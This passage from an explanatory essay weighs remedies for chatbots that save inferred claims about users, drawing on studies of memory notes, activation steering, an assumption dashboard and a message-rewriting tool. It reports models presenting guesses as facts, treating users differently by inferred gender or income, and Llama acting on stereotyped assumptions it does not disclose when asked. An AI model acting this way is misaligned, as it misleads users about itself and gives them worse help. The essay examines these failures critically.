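"User is burned out" would do less damage if the chatbot also saved the date, the message it came from, and a note that the model had inferred it. The entry could also expire after three months unless the student brought up burnout again. A model that received the whole entry could treat the claim as an old guess, and a user who deleted the original chat could also delete everything inferred from it.

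| Remedy | Closest current feature | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Record the source of each entry | ChatGPT can list sources behind a personalized answer, but the list may be incomplete | The system keeps the user's original words, which may be more sensitive than the note |
| Date entries and let them expire | ChatGPT updates memories of dated events, such as a trip that has ended | A lasting fact, such as an allergy, might expire too |
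| Confirm sensitive entries | Claude leaves sensitive subjects out unless the user opts in, but this covers whole subjects and not single entries | Interruptions |
| Let users correct what is saved | ChatGPT and Gemini have editable summaries, and Claude has editable topics | Users have to do the checking, and ChatGPT's summary may leave things out |

None of these features shows a user whether an entry is something they said or something the model inferred. This is probably the most important gap for the problem of invented life stories, and it looks fairly easy to fix. A model can label an entry as stated or inferred when it saves it, while it still has the original message. The label would sometimes be wrong, but a later model that receives only the note has no basis for deciding which it was.

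Users would find it tedious to confirm every note, but might not mind confirming only the risky ones. In the study by Dash and colleagues, people with any notes had about 32 each. Of these notes, 7 percent held specially protected data and 9 percent had weak or no support. Confirming both kinds would mean about five confirmations per person, or fewer if the groups overlap, and the study recruited only people with at least 90 days of active use. Checking for weak support would matter most for a note like "User has strict parents", which a rule about sensitive subjects would miss.

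This estimate comes from ChatGPT's old system of saved notes, and a system that condenses years of chats may produce many more claims. Asking users to confirm a guess can also make things worse. If a chatbot asks, "Should I remember that you're burned out?", the student may agree because it sounds plausible, and the guess will then look like something the student said.

ChatGPT's newer controls also let users say which topics it should bring up and when. OpenAI doesn't explain in its post on dreaming whether a topic that ChatGPT has stopped bringing up can still affect its answers. If it can, a student who tells ChatGPT not to mention burnout may still get advice based on it and be less likely to notice.

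Users who don't trust these controls can avoid memory altogether. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026) reports that some chatbots offer temporary chats, which their companies don't use for memory or training. The student would have to explain their situation in each new chat, but could choose how much to share.

### Correcting the model's picture directly

Developers could also change the model's internal picture of the user. Neplenbroek and colleagues tried this on conversations in which users had stated one identity and then talked about interests stereotypically linked to another. They changed the activations h in some of the model's layers to

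h′ = h + N w

where w is the set of probe weights for the identity that the user had stated, and N is the strength of the push, which the researchers chose separately for each model.

After steering, the most probable next word after "I think the race of this user is", or a similar sentence, was the user's stated group in more than 77 percent of conversations and, for many groups, in all conversations. Without steering, Gemma's most probable gender matched the stated one in only 69 percent of conversations on neutral topics.

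The 77 percent refers to probabilities inside the model, not the share of users who got a suitable answer. The answers did improve in one respect, since the models mentioned the stated identity more often, even OLMo, which had tended to lose track of it. But as the researchers increased N, which strengthened the push, the answers mentioned the user's group more and more until they contained nothing else.

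A gentler push may still be unwelcome, since a woman who mentions her gender when asking for help with a spreadsheet probably doesn't want it to feature in the answer. Changing one trait can also alter others, as it did when Holmov and colleagues edited single attributes in Llama's representation of the user.

Neplenbroek and colleagues steered the models towards "no information" when users hadn't stated an identity, but this generally failed. For some attributes, the stereotyped group became less probable as the next word, but the models named that group more often than before when answering indirect questions. Answers to direct questions barely changed.

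The researchers don't explain this failure. One possibility is that the probe learned "no information" from greetings like "Hello, I want to ask you some questions." The direction that separates such a greeting from "Hello, I am a 16-year-old" may be largely unrelated to the associations that build up over six rounds of conversation about food and hobbies.

Steering therefore worked best for keeping a model to something the user had said. The student never described their parents' character, so there is no stated fact to steer the model back to. A developer would also need a probe for strict parents and for every other detail a model might invent.

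### Showing users the model's assumptions

In 2024, Chen and colleagues built a dashboard that let users correct a chatbot's assumptions about them. Next to the conversation, it showed the chatbot's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, with a confidence percentage for each. A user could set an attribute manually, for example by changing "male" to 100 percent, and have the chatbot answer again.

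Nineteen people tried the dashboard while planning a party outfit, a trip and an exercise programme. They did one task with an ordinary chatbot, one with the readings visible, and one with both readings and controls. They strongly wanted to see the readings (6.1 out of 7 on average) and use the controls (6.0), and were significantly more willing to use the dashboard than the ordinary chatbot.

After six rounds of conversation, the readings for age, gender and education were right 78 percent of the time. One participant hadn't expected them to be so accurate "just with the little information that I provided." All 19 participants had a degree, 17 were under 35, and 11 were women, so a dashboard that showed "adult, female, college-educated" to everybody would have been right about 86 percent of the time, assuming that nobody was over 64. Averaged over all rounds, the readings were less accurate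 for women (59 percent) than for men (70 percent).

The controls were more useful than the accuracy figures suggest, because participants used them to find out how the chatbot treats other people. One man asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, set his socioeconomic status towards "low", and got an eight-day trip. A woman found that she got better answers when she set her gender to male. She told the researchers that this made her sad, and it lowered her trust in the chatbot. She had good reason to trust it less, so that loss of trust is not purely a drawback.

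Participants also raised more personal concerns. Five found it uncomfortable to see the chatbot's inferences about them, and seven worried about privacy. One pointed out that a poor user might have to label themselves as poor to get suitable advice.

The readings came from probes trained on role-played chats, so they could easily be wrong about the model's picture of a real user. But the researchers noticed several times that a reading was wrong about the person and still matched the chatbot's behaviour. For instance, the dashboard classified one man as female while the chatbot was recommending dresses to him, which is the kind of error a dashboard should reveal.

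The study didn't measure whether anyone ended up with better advice, and most participants came from science or technology backgrounds. Each also used the dashboard for only one session, when it was new and fun. Extending the dashboard to life stories would be difficult. Four attributes fit beside a conversation, but a hundred would be tiring to check, and the display would still need to show that the model had linked the student's upbringing to their burnout.

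### Rewriting messages before sending them

Users can also reveal less about themselves. Dash and colleagues built the Attribution Shield, a tool that imitates ChatGPT's memory to predict what note it might save about the user from a message, then suggests a less personal wording. For example, it would replace "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" with "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

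The researchers adapted three open models for the task in two ways, by fine-tuning them on data from five users and by putting ten examples in the prompt. They report that over 94 percent of the rewritten messages prevent attribution to the user. The figure is based on about 36 pairs of original and rewritten messages, in which GPT-4o judged which message attributed less to the user. GPT-4o chose the rewrite in 94.4 percent of pairs for the fine-tuned version and in all of them for the prompted version. With so few pairs, the true rate for the fine-tuned version could plausibly be between about 82 and 98 percent.

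A rewritten message can be less personal than the original and still reveal a lot. Dash and colleagues didn't test whether ChatGPT saves fewer notes when it receives the rewritten messages. It may not, because in their data ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana" after receiving "Give me bands like Nirvana," which includes no statement about the user.

They also claim that the rewrites preserve the usefulness of the original messages. Depending on the model and method, the rewrites scored between 0.38 and 0.59 out of 1 for similarity in meaning to the originals. These scores are modest, but they don't refute the claim, because a good rewrite removes part of the meaning on purpose. Comparing ChatGPT's answers to the original and rewritten messages is more informative. Two of the researchers did this for the same 36 messages and judged that usefulness survived in 91 percent of cases for the prompted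 version and 87 percent for the fine-tuned one.

The tool's developers judged that the rewrites usually worked, though users might have judged them more harshly. The failures matter because some questions are mainly about the personal details. In one example, a woman describes her weight, symptoms and a high blood-sugar result. The fine-tuned model's rewrite asks about diabetes on the basis of "their personal data and symptoms", which gives ChatGPT very little information to use in its answer.

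The tool could also become annoying. GPT-4o found personal data to remove in at least 12,784 of the volunteers' 22,971 messages, so a tool that suggested a rewrite every time would interrupt them on more than half of their messages. The researchers ran the tool on their institute's own servers, but most people would have to send their unedited messages to another company to use it.

The student could get much of the benefit by rewording the question as "How can someone tell their parents that they're leaving a course?" The chatbot would probably still assume that the question was about the student, but it wouldn't try to explain the three weeks of silence, because the question doesn't mention it.

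### Why asking the chatbot is a weak check

The most popular remedy is to ask the chatbot what information it has about the user. In 2024, many people asked ChatGPT to tell them something about themselves that they might not know. In *ChatGPT will happily write you a thinly disguised horoscope*, Willison (2024) warned readers not to mistake the answers for deep insight.

The Star's *4 prompts that can tell you what chatbots really know about you* (2026), a column by Brian X. Chen, offers prompts for finding out what ChatGPT and Gemini have inferred about their users. One asks the chatbot to predict how the user would handle money, stress and conflict, which the user has never discussed with it. The chatbot has to guess, so the user may come away with a story that it made up in response to the prompt.

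Some answers do contain real inferences. Forward Future's *Your chatbot has a file on you* describes a test in which chatbots guessed someone's income from a German car and a nanny's contract, and a chronic foot problem from a year of questions about toe pain. The user can check the evidence for both guesses. The test also produced a psychological profile that included "trust issues", which is much harder to trace to any evidence and which many people would accept as a description of themselves.

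When users ask a chatbot what it assumes about them, its answer can also leave out assumptions that affect its behaviour. Choi and colleagues' decoder found more of Llama's assumptions in its activations than direct questions revealed, and Llama sometimes wrote as if users belonged to a stereotyped group that it rarely named when they asked. An answer that mentions no assumption about race is therefore poor evidence that the model has made none.

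In its post on dreaming, OpenAI nevertheless recommends this method, telling users who want more detail than the memory summary gives to "just chat with the model". That may work well for plain facts, such as which camera someone owns. For guesses about character, it has the weaknesses described above, and the answer also becomes part of the chat history. If the student asks about their blind spots and the chatbot suggests perfectionism, its memory may later include perfectionism as a fact about them.

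Asking the chatbot for evidence makes its answer easier to judge. If it quotes a message, the student can check whether they wrote it and whether it supports the claim, although that message may not be what led the model to make the claim. Reading the saved entries is better still, and people in the EU and California also have a legal right to request a copy of the data the company holds about them.

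The student could check for assumptions that appear in none of these places by asking "What should I do next year?" several times with memory on and several times with it off. The repeats are necessary because a chatbot's answers vary by chance. If it keeps recommending rest and an easy job only when memory is on, something in memory is probably responsible. The comparison won't show which entry is responsible, and it can't reveal anything the model infers from the question itself, because the question is the same both times.
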